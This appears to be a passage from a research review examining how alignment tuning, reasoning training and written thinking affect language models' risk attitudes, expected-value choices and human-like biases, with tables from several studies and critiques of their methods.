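In the largest comparison of matched pairs, Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of models from 23 families predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games. This is different from testing how much risk the models prefer, because someone who would never buy a lottery ticket can still predict that others will. The study calls the tuned versions "aligned", which usually means they had both instruction tuning and preference training.

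For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of play, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible action. They then correlated these probabilities with what people had done. The version with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded pairs in which neither version reached a correlation of 0.3, and pairs that gave too little probability to the listed actions.

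Pretrained models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both versions received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, so the format explains part of the advantage, but pretrained models still won more often with either format. Without any exclusions, pretrained models won 380 comparisons and aligned models won 100.

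Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, while real players also bluff and retaliate. The pattern within bargaining games supports this account. Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, before players had anything to retaliate against, but pretrained models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

The result also reversed for simple gambles. The test used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, against an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise $1. Between 28 and 31 people answered each choice. Of the 90 model pairs left after exclusions, the aligned version's choices correlated better with people's in 62 and the pretrained version's in 28. This 2.2 to 1 advantage is much smaller than the one pretrained models had in the repeated games.

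The average advantage hides a large difference between model families. These are some of the correlations with people's lottery choices:

| Model | Pretrained | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Yi 34B | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The pretrained version had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, the aligned version had it in 8, and the other three pairs were tied to two decimal places. The larger pretrained Qwen models already predicted these choices well. Tuning may have helped mainly where the pretrained model handled the questions poorly. If so, the improvement reflects better comprehension rather than a change in preferences.

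A model's choices can correlate perfectly with people's even if its attitude to risk is very different. Suppose that people choose the riskier option 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in three problems, and a model chooses it with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%. The correlation is 1 because the model's probabilities rise linearly with people's, but the model takes the risk 20% of the time on average, while people take it 50% of the time. A model with probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95% would have the same correlation, even though it would take the risk much more often than people do.

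Correlation with people's choices also doesn't show whether a model has human-like biases or just chooses the higher expected value. If most people choose the option with the higher expected value, a model that simply calculates expected values will predict their choices fairly well. The success of aligned models on lotteries therefore doesn't show whether tuning made them more cautious, more human-like or better at arithmetic. Testing the models on problems where most people reject the option with the higher expected value would distinguish human-like biases from expected-value choice.

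### The direction of the change

Matched comparisons point towards greater caution after tuning more often than away from it, but not consistently. This evidence comes from a handful of small models, and Qwen2.5's fitted risk attitude barely changed. Tuning has a clearer effect on how strongly models respond to instructions about risk.

Wang and colleagues gave their models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, in which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Some prompts were neutral, some described a cautious person, such as a retiree who can't afford losses, and some described an aggressive investor.

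| Model | Cautious prompts | Neutral prompts | Aggressive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 21.36 | 27.76 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14.69 | 25.64 | 42.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 17.92 | 26.92 | 38.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.92 | 22.72 | 44.60 |

Under neutral prompts, the tuned versions scored 2 to 4 points lower, but all four models still fell in the "average" category on the researchers' scale. Tuning had a larger effect on the gap between scores under cautious and aggressive prompts, which grew from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Scores under aggressive prompts rose by 11 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen, so tuning did not simply make these models risk-averse.

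## Comparing immediate answers with answers after written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether reasoning changes a model's choices is to ask it the same questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once for an answer after written reasoning. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. Instead of gambles, it used 150 problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A late version of GPT-3 solved 5% of them, while ChatGPT-4 solved 96%. ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% when the researchers barred it from writing out its reasoning, so most of the improvement came from changes in the model itself.

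### Consistency with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues compared models with and without thinking, meaning written reasoning before the answer, on the four consistency axioms of expected utility theory.

| Axiom | Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between the same two options in both orders | Changing the choice with the order, or calling the options incomparable |
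| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Continuity | Choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | Choose between two options, then again after the same third outcome is mixed into both | Reversing the choice |

Models that reasoned first passed more of these tests, across model families and sizes. The researchers always took each model's most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the failures.

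The continuity and independence tests are easier than they look because their prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model can pass them by pursuing that goal, without having consistent preferences of its own. The completeness and transitivity questions often left the goal open, and some were moral choices, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life. They are therefore better evidence of the preferences a model shows without instructions.

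The published example of an independence question is also easy. The first option has a 67% chance of paying $30, the second has a 67% chance of paying $20, and both otherwise pay $10. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the first, whatever their attitude to risk. A model with a strong certainty effect would therefore pass this question, but it would fail the classic pair of problems based on a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

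The written reasoning sometimes digresses from comparing the amounts. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote at length about whether an AI can have preferences and whether the user expected the answer "Indifferent". Its reasoning settled on "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

### Expected-value choice in Qwen3-4B

Tak and colleagues used only Qwen3-4B with thinking on for their main estimates of risk attitude, because they considered models without thinking too inconsistent to have a meaningful utility function. The model chose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a stated 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. These prompts did not give the model a goal.

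With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values crossed. The questions are spaced too widely to measure its attitude to risk exactly. Even a perfect switch would only show that its certainty equivalents were between about 95% and 105% of expected value, or that its power-utility exponent was between about 0.96 and 1.04. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would take the sure amount in nearly all of these questions.

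The researchers also fitted the curvature of utility and the weighting of probabilities. Both came out close to linear. For the weights they used the function

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a),

which equals the stated probability when a and b are both 1. However, gambles with a single prize can't fully separate this function from the utility function. If a = 1, the weight is p^b, and a prize x with probability p is worth p^b · x^r. When b equals r, this is (px)^r, which ranks every such gamble by its expected value. A chooser with b = r = 0.8 would therefore make the same choices as one with b = r = 1. The fits show that the model's choices follow expected value, but not that its utility and probability weights are each linear. Gambles with two prizes above zero would help to distinguish these possibilities.

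To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14. Qwen3-4B with thinking showed little loss aversion. Its coefficient was about 1, meaning it accepted flips roughly when the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. A chooser with the human benchmark coefficient of 2.25 and otherwise linear values would accept only 4 of the 100 combinations of gain and loss.

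A prompt can easily override this behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even when the prompt asked for only mild fear. In their illustration, the model reasons that expected value favours the gamble but rejects it because the user wants it to show fear. Written reasoning seems to help the model pursue whatever goal it finds in the prompt, with profit as the default when a question is about money.

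### The same gambles without thinking

With thinking turned off, the choice curves in the appendices were often nearly flat, meaning a model took the gamble about equally often whether its expected value was above or below the sure amount. Turning thinking on made the curves much steeper. The Qwen3 models provide the cleanest evidence, because the researchers tested the same weights in both modes. They also compared the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo3-7B, but those versions were trained differently, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

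A flat curve could mean either that the model ignores expected values or that it is too cautious to accept any gamble in the set. A chooser with an exponent of 0.7 would take the sure amount every time, because even the best gambles have an expected value only 15% above it. Its curve would be flat at zero even though its preferences were consistent. A wider range of gambles would show where such a chooser switches.

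Results from the other tasks suggest that at least some models were not using the numbers. When several models answered the coin-flip task without thinking, the fits implied that a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept. In a task about unknown odds, Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose according to the order of the options. Reasoning seems to have improved these models' grasp of the task. It would be misleading to say that it removed an aversion to risk, because neither pattern looks like caution.

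Switching thinking off doesn't guarantee an immediate answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which tested models including Qwen3-4B, reports that language models can keep reasoning when told not to. If models did this in the gambling tasks, the comparison would understate the effect of reasoning. Researchers can check for this by recording everything the model writes before its answer.

### Unknown odds and buying prices

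Some departures from standard theory remained even with reasoning. Tak and colleagues asked models to choose between two urns of 50 balls, with the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Qwen3-4B with thinking strongly preferred the known urn, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. Most of the other models also preferred it, with or without thinking, and more strongly than people usually do.

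This preference is compatible with choosing by expected value. The chance of red is 50% for both urns if there is no reason to expect more balls of one colour, so choosing the known urn doesn't lower the expected payoff. Models that follow expected value can still prefer the safer of two options when their expected values are equal. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano took 99.9% of gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2% of those with a lower one. When the expected values were equal, it gambled 14% of the time.

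Raising the prize for the unknown urn would show how much expected value a model would give up to avoid unknown odds. Offering the same bets on black would test whether its choices are consistent. A model that estimates that the unknown urn has fewer red balls should prefer that urn when black wins. If it chose the known urn for both colours, no single estimate of the unknown urn's mixture could explain its choices.

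The prices that models put on ordinary objects are harder to defend. People usually demand more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it (the endowment effect). Qwen3-4B with thinking did the opposite. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for items such as a mug or a notebook but sell them for as little as $5.17. Someone could sell it an item at the first price and buy it back at the second, gaining $2.72 each time.

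All the tested models, including those without thinking, had this reversed gap, an inconsistency in the opposite direction from the human bias. Tak and colleagues suspected that the word "sell" implied wanting to get rid of the item, so they also described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The average selling price was then $4.13, still well below the buying price. They suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask for a fair price instead of the best one.

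### Portfolio choices in a single letter

Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse when they had to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. The estimated strength of risk aversion, β, ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. It was 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.005 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The range matters most for volatile investments. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen3-8B's estimate implies a certainty equivalent of about 7.1% under the researchers' utility function. Ministral's implies that it would accept a sure loss of about 1.4% to avoid the portfolio. The menus did not include sure returns, so these figures extrapolate from the fitted function.

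The models' caution can't come from a failure to calculate expected returns, because the menu listed them and a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger of two percentages. The order of the options didn't decide most of their choices either. When the option with the higher return also had the higher risk, the seven open models picked the same position in both orders only 14% of the time.

In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster report asking four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table compares the estimates of determinism, in score points per unit of value, and position bias, in score points. For position bias, positive values indicate a bias towards the first option.

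| Model | β, immediate | β, after reasoning | Determinism, immediate | Determinism, after reasoning | Position bias, immediate | Position bias, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.305 | −1.141 |

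Reasoning made all four models more deterministic, though only slightly for Gemma. Risk aversion fell by almost half in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. None of the models became risk-neutral. The researchers give no standard errors for the estimates after reasoning, so the two increases may be noise.

Reasoning may not have caused the falls in β either, because asking for an explanation also changes the prompt. In a separate check without reasoning, Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table. Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk-neutral, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. The table reduced measured risk aversion more than reasoning did in both models. A better control would give both conditions the same prompt except for a final instruction to answer at once or to reason first.

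Position bias became stronger in all four models after written reasoning, and Qwen switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Higher determinism could explain part of the increase, because it magnifies every influence on the scores. Dividing position bias by determinism removes that effect and expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return. For Llama, being listed first had the same effect as 4.5 extra points of return before reasoning and 14.4 after. The size of the bias grew from 3.9 points to 6.4 for Ministral, from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma, and from 1.0 to 1.9 for Qwen. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalize a preference for one position instead of correcting it.

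### Longer thinking and six biases

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. The test used 30 short management scenarios covering six human biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with a feature meant to trigger the bias, such as an irrelevant number or a description in terms of losses. Seven models from four families answered each question ten times, on scales of 7 or 11 options. Reasoning models had thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The experiment took 12,350 calls.

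The limits didn't control the amount of thinking as intended. Kraishan recorded how many tokens each model actually used, on average:

| Thinking limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 thinking model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,074 | 1,188 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,321 | 1,555 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,440 | 1,605 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,436 | 1,617 |

Only Claude and GPT-5.1 could answer without thinking, so they are the only models whose immediate and reasoned answers can be compared using the same weights. Claude used more thinking tokens as the limit rose, but never came close to the higher limits. GPT-5.1 used about the same small number at every limit above zero. The results therefore provide little evidence about how thousands of extra tokens would affect the answers.

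The bias score is

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options on the scale and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score matches the human bias. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 means that the trigger moved the average answer by one option in the human direction.

More thinking did not reliably shrink the scores in any model. Their average size stayed about the same in Claude and rose slightly in GPT-5.1 once it began to think. In both models, the direction of the scores moved further from the human pattern. The fitted trends imply a total shift of about −0.05 for Claude between no thinking and 620 tokens of thinking, and about −0.07 for GPT-5.1 between no thinking and 118 tokens. On an 11-option scale, that is roughly half an option for Claude and three-quarters for GPT-5.1.

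Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.16, and no amount of thinking reliably reduced it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered the score on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and the change was not statistically significant.

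Framing, by contrast, had a negative average score, −0.34. Changing the description still shifted the models' answers, but in the opposite direction from people's. Loss aversion had the most negative average, −0.59, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the 95% interval is −0.91 to 0.03.

The study's main measure is hard to interpret for the loss-aversion scenarios. Kraishan treats any difference between the two versions of a scenario as sensitivity to something irrelevant, so a score further from zero in either direction counts as more bias. But Kraishan points out that a risk-neutral chooser would produce negative scores on the loss-aversion scenarios. If so, the two versions differ in something that matters to the decision, and a model that moved closer to choosing by expected value would appear more biased. The fact that the overall measure didn't fall is therefore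 weak evidence about gambles. The anchoring result doesn't have this problem, because the irrelevant number should not affect a risk-neutral chooser.

Thinking also had no uniform effect in other tests of judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched thinking on and off in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, and measured how much different sources influenced them. Sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varied thinking effort on 285 prompts in which a model could put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing physical consequences. Several models did this less often with more thinking, but others did not follow that trend.

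### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether a calculation can settle the question. For a gamble with one prize and a stated probability, a model that aims for profit can multiply the prize by its probability and compare the result with the sure amount. A small model may fail at this without written reasoning, so reasoning has a large effect. The portfolio menus already give the expected returns, so the model only has to decide how much extra return would justify the extra risk, and arithmetic can't settle that without a stated goal. Reasoning may even lead to more caution here, since writing about investment usually recommends weighing return against risk. An anchoring question often gives the model no better number to replace the irrelevant one.

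Model size is a less convincing explanation for the conflict over risk attitudes, because Qwen3-8B was tested in both sets of experiments. In Tak and colleagues' gambles, thinking made models follow expected value more closely, and the Qwen3 models' fitted utility was close to linear. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, Qwen3-8B was slightly more risk-averse after reasoning. Size may still affect how much reasoning helps, since a larger model that already handles the numbers well in an immediate answer, as ChatGPT-4 did with the trick problems, has less room to improve.

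The experiments also used different kinds of reasoning. Qwen3's thinking mode comes from reasoning training, while Buchanan and Foster used a prompt that asked for an explanation, and most of their four models had no reasoning training. A few sentences of explanation from an ordinary assistant may not have the same effect as a long calculation from a model trained to check its work.

An experiment could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the kind of reasoning. A portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% can also be described as an even chance of gaining 32% or losing 8%. One with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% becomes an even chance of gaining 15% or losing 5%. An experimenter could give Qwen3-8B both descriptions and ask for an immediate answer, a short explanation, or an answer in thinking mode. If thinking made the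 model risk-neutral only when the prompt listed the payoffs and probabilities, the effect would depend on the form of the question. If thinking made the model risk-neutral with both descriptions and a short explanation did not, the effect would depend on the kind of reasoning.

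## Comparing reasoning-trained models with conversational models

Switching written reasoning on and off can't show what reasoning training does to a model. Ge and colleagues instead compared reasoning models with conversational ones, using seven commercial models, seven open ones, and six checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They conclude that reasoning models choose much like an expected-value maximizer, that conversational models do not, and that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. They have good evidence that the two groups differ, but much weaker evidence that this training is the cause.

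### Three pairs of gambles

Every question came from one of three pairs:

| One option | Other option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Each pair had a gain version and a loss version. The pairs resembled famous psychology questions, but the researchers changed the numbers so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data.

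Some questions stated the odds. Others gave a history for each option, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random with the same odds. With four draws at each length, there were 6 questions with stated odds and 48 with histories. The researchers presented the options in both orders and used three instructions: reply with a letter only, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. That made 54 × 2 × 3 = 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times. The researchers also gave the same pairs of options to 360 people in the United States, though not with all three instructions.

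For each question, they recorded how often each model chose a given option. They then correlated these rates with those of other models and of people, and with the choices of *economicus*, their risk-neutral reference chooser.

### Two clusters of models

The leading commercial models formed two clusters. The reasoning cluster included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the conversational cluster included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

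| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models in the same cluster | above 0.8, mostly about 0.9 or higher |
| Two models in different clusters | typically about 0.6 or lower |
| Reasoning models and *economicus* | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models and *economicus* | below 0.5 |
| People and *economicus* | 0.14 |
| People and the most similar model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 |

The clusters remained when Ge and colleagues resampled the answers 1,000 times. When they reworded the opening of the prompt for eight models, reasoning models still had an average correlation of 0.91 with each other, compared with 0.31 with conversational models. These checks make it unlikely that random replies or one particular wording produced the clusters, but they can't show whether the clusters would appear with other gambles.

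People's correlation of 0.14 doesn't mean that they generally ignore expected value. The researchers attribute the correlation to their own choice of gambles, which emphasise the ways people depart from expected value. Some of these departures also sacrifice very little expected value. Someone who takes the 34% chance of 96 over the 33% chance of 100 gives up only 1%.

The conversational models aren't good stand-ins for people either. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice rates had a correlation of 0.42 with people's, so they account for only about 18% of the variation in people's rates. The other leading models did worse.

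Conversational models differed from reasoning models mainly in being much less consistent. All the models tended to repeat their answer when given exactly the same question again, but conversational models often changed it when the options swapped places, when the request for an explanation changed, or when gains became losses.

People resembled the reasoning models in their low sensitivity to order and framing, but averaging could explain this. Ge and colleagues treat all participants as a single chooser and call a chooser consistent if its preference reverses when gains become losses. If half the participants picked the 80% chance of 5,000 in both the gain and loss versions, and the other half picked the certain 3,500 in both, the group would score as perfectly consistent even though nobody had reversed their choice.

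A model that shows the usual human framing effect also passes this test, so a high score doesn't rule the effect out. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, measured the effect directly. When they gave the models no extra information, all six chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, with differences of 27 to 79 percentage points.

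### Stated odds and histories

Ge and colleagues call the difference between choices with stated odds and choices with histories the description-history gap. When shown histories, every leading commercial model became less like *economicus* and more like people. The change was large for the conversational models, modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models probably became more similar to people because people changed too, choosing more like *economicus* when they saw histories.

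Open reasoning models were less robust than the commercial ones. When they were given histories of outcomes instead of stated odds, nearly all of them moved far from choosing by expected value, though models with about 30 billion parameters moved less than those with 7 billion.

Psychologists have found a similar gap between people who read the odds and people who learn them from experience. People who see outcomes one at a time may forget some of them, but the models had the whole list of outcomes in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain the gap in the models.

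Histories make the task harder partly because the model has to work out the frequencies itself and partly because a short history can misrepresent the true odds. For example, a 20% chance of 4 has a higher expected value than a 10% chance of 7, but if each history has 20 payoffs, the 10% chance of 7 will have the higher average about 41% of the time. A chooser who calculates the averages correctly will then prefer the option with the lower true expected value. The prompt also doesn't say that future payoffs will follow the same odds as past ones.

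The length of the lists is an unlikely explanation. Even 100 payoffs take up a small fraction of the text these models can read at once. If counting were the main difficulty, longer lists should have led to worse choices, but the leading conversational models chose more like *economicus* with 100 payoffs than with 20. This improvement fits better with the idea that chance runs in the shorter lists influenced the models.

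### Short and mathematical explanations

Most conversational models chose more like *economicus* when asked for a one-sentence explanation. They often chose less like it when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, moved away from *economicus* with both kinds of explanation.

The reasoning models varied more. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math 7B were stable under all three instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. Qwen3-30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

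Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack mathematical training, so asking them for mathematics produces more words without better reasoning. Another possibility is that many explanations came after the choice and so couldn't affect it. Models were told to give "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which may have led them to write the letter first. The experiment would then show how models react to a request for an explanation, rather than how they choose after reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate responses that began with the letter from those that began with the explanation.

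The limit on reply length may also have affected the results. The researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens and left out any that contained no valid choice. Mathematical explanations are longer, so they are more likely to hit the cap. Reasoning models can also write far more than the cap allows. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 models, the reasoning versions averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, and the developers allowed up to 32,768 when testing them.

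Choosing between two gambles takes less work than solving a hard mathematics problem, so many replies may have fitted within the cap. Ge and colleagues don't report how many were invalid. In their error estimates, they assume about 20 valid replies per condition, which is what ten repetitions in two orders would give if nearly every reply was usable. Invalid replies may therefore have been rare overall, but a few models could still have produced many.

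### Risk attitude and determinism

The researchers also fitted prospect theory to the choices, with separate determinism values for gains and losses. These are some of the estimates with stated odds, where r is the exponent and γ the probability weighting:

| Chooser | r | γ | Determinism, gains | Determinism, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
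| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

Taken at face value, the fits give the two DeepSeek models almost the same attitude to risk as each other and as people. The models differ mainly in determinism. DeepSeek-Chat's fitted values predict that it chooses the gain with the higher expected value between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the time, depending on the pair. Raising its determinism to DeepSeek-R1's 832, with r and γ unchanged, would lift all three rates above 95%. The fits therefore attribute the difference in choice rates almost entirely to determinism, though the rates alone could suggest that reasoning training had removed an aversion to risk.

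Low determinism in these fits can reflect position bias rather than hesitation. The formula ignores the order of the options, so the fit counts its effect as randomness. Position bias could explain much of the low determinism in the conversational models, which answered any one question consistently but often changed their answers when the options were reordered. In the human estimates, low determinism also reflects disagreement among the participants.

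The similar exponents don't show that the models share a risk attitude either, because quite different attitudes can produce the same choices when there are only three pairs of gambles. The table compares three combinations of r and γ, with determinism set to 1,000 and the larger payoff in each pair scaled to 1. The middle columns show how often each combination predicts choosing the option with the higher expected value, and the last column gives the certainty equivalent it implies for a 50% chance of 20 tokens.

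| r | γ | 100 or 96 | 5,000 or 3,500 | 7 or 4 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.81 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 8.7 tokens |
| 1 | 1 | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 10 tokens |
| 1.33 | 1.16 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 11.7 tokens |

The top row uses GPT-5.1's estimates and the bottom row uses Olmo 3 7B Think's. One set describes a risk-averse chooser and the other a risk-seeking one, but the two sets predict almost identical choices. These estimates therefore can't show whether reasoning training removed risk aversion, left it in place or reversed it.

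The uncertainty estimates have the same problem. GPT-5.1's exponent is 0.87, but its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35. The fitting procedure seems to have settled on one solution for the original data and another for the resampled data. For people, the interval runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which includes both extreme caution and strong risk-seeking. The interval for DeepSeek-R1's determinism for gains runs from 832 to 832, probably because the search never moved from its starting value.

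The problem also arises outside language models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of statistical methods, examines choices in which the chooser's beliefs and utilities are both unknown. Such choices can show how strongly the chooser responds to differences in value, but they provide little information about the beliefs and utilities.

The histories provide better evidence about risk attitude. Each pair appeared as eight histories whose frequencies differed by chance, so the model in effect faced 24 pairs of gambles instead of three. This is probably why the estimates are more precise. Across the three commercial reasoning models, the intervals for r run from 0.96 to 1.03, and γ is close to 1. Those values imply a certainty equivalent for a coin flip of about 97% to 102% of expected value. This is the best evidence in the study that these models are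 close to risk-neutral.

The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain than those for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. An alternative formula, with a loss-aversion parameter and a single determinism value, puts Gemini's certainty equivalent at about 84% of expected value, compared with 102% for GPT-5.1 and 103% for DeepSeek-R1.

People's exponent with histories was 0.98, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.19, so they could also be risk-neutral on average. Their determinism was only 7 for both gains and losses, while GPT-5.1's was 460 for gains and 1,000 for losses, so determinism is again the clearest difference.

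### Which part of the training matters

Ge and colleagues compared reasoning and conversational versions of the same open models to find out which training makes the two groups differ. Each cell gives determinism for gains, then for losses.

| Model | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
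| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds were stated, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was far more deterministic in every comparison. The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the groups, but the versions also differ in other ways.

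Comparing the two Qwen2.5 models comes closest to testing the effect of training on mathematics itself. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate series of models with their own fine-tuning data and their own model for scoring answers. The fine-tuning data included step-by-step solutions, so the mathematics model also learned to write out its working.

Its advantage also nearly disappeared when gambles were presented as lists of past payoffs, with its determinism for gains falling from 1,000 to 7. A gamble with stated odds looks much more like a mathematics exercise than such a list does. Using a far larger set of lotteries, Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model was less predictable than the instruction-tuned version.

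Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. The Think model first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.27 million examples. By the counts in the *Olmo 3* paper, about 38% of these were mathematics, 30% were code, and 20% were chat and instruction following. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suspect that the supervised stage caused the difference. With stated odds, the 7B Think model already chose almost perfectly by expected value after that stage, so the later stages could improve little. With histories, there was more room for improvement, and DPO raised the 7B model's determinism from 21.7 to 1,000 for gains and from 10.6 to 824 for losses. The 32B model was already fairly deterministic before DPO and showed no similar increase.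 An inconsistent pattern across the two sizes therefore doesn't rule out an effect of DPO on the smaller model.

This DPO stage also can't show whether alignment tuning makes models cautious, because the developers aimed to improve reasoning rather than harmlessness. They built the preference data by pairing answers from a strong reasoning model with answers from a much weaker one.

The Instruct model's training history is harder to reconcile with the claim about mathematics. Ge and colleagues note that its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, so both versions had trained on the same roughly 860,000 mathematics examples. With stated odds, the Instruct model's determinism fell from 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses at that checkpoint to 309 and 130 after its own supervised stage. Mathematical training is therefore not enough to keep a model choosing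 by expected value. The difference between the two versions came with the additional training that made the Instruct model conversational, and it can't be due to the Think model's supervised stage, because both went through it.

The Instruct model's later training also improved its mathematics, at least in the larger version. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 12.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems after supervised fine-tuning and 67.8% at the end of training. Ge and colleagues tested only the 7B Instruct model, whose determinism for gains went from 309 to 320 and then to 215 over the same part of training. Testing the 32B checkpoints on the gambles would show whether expected-value choice improves along with mathematical skill.

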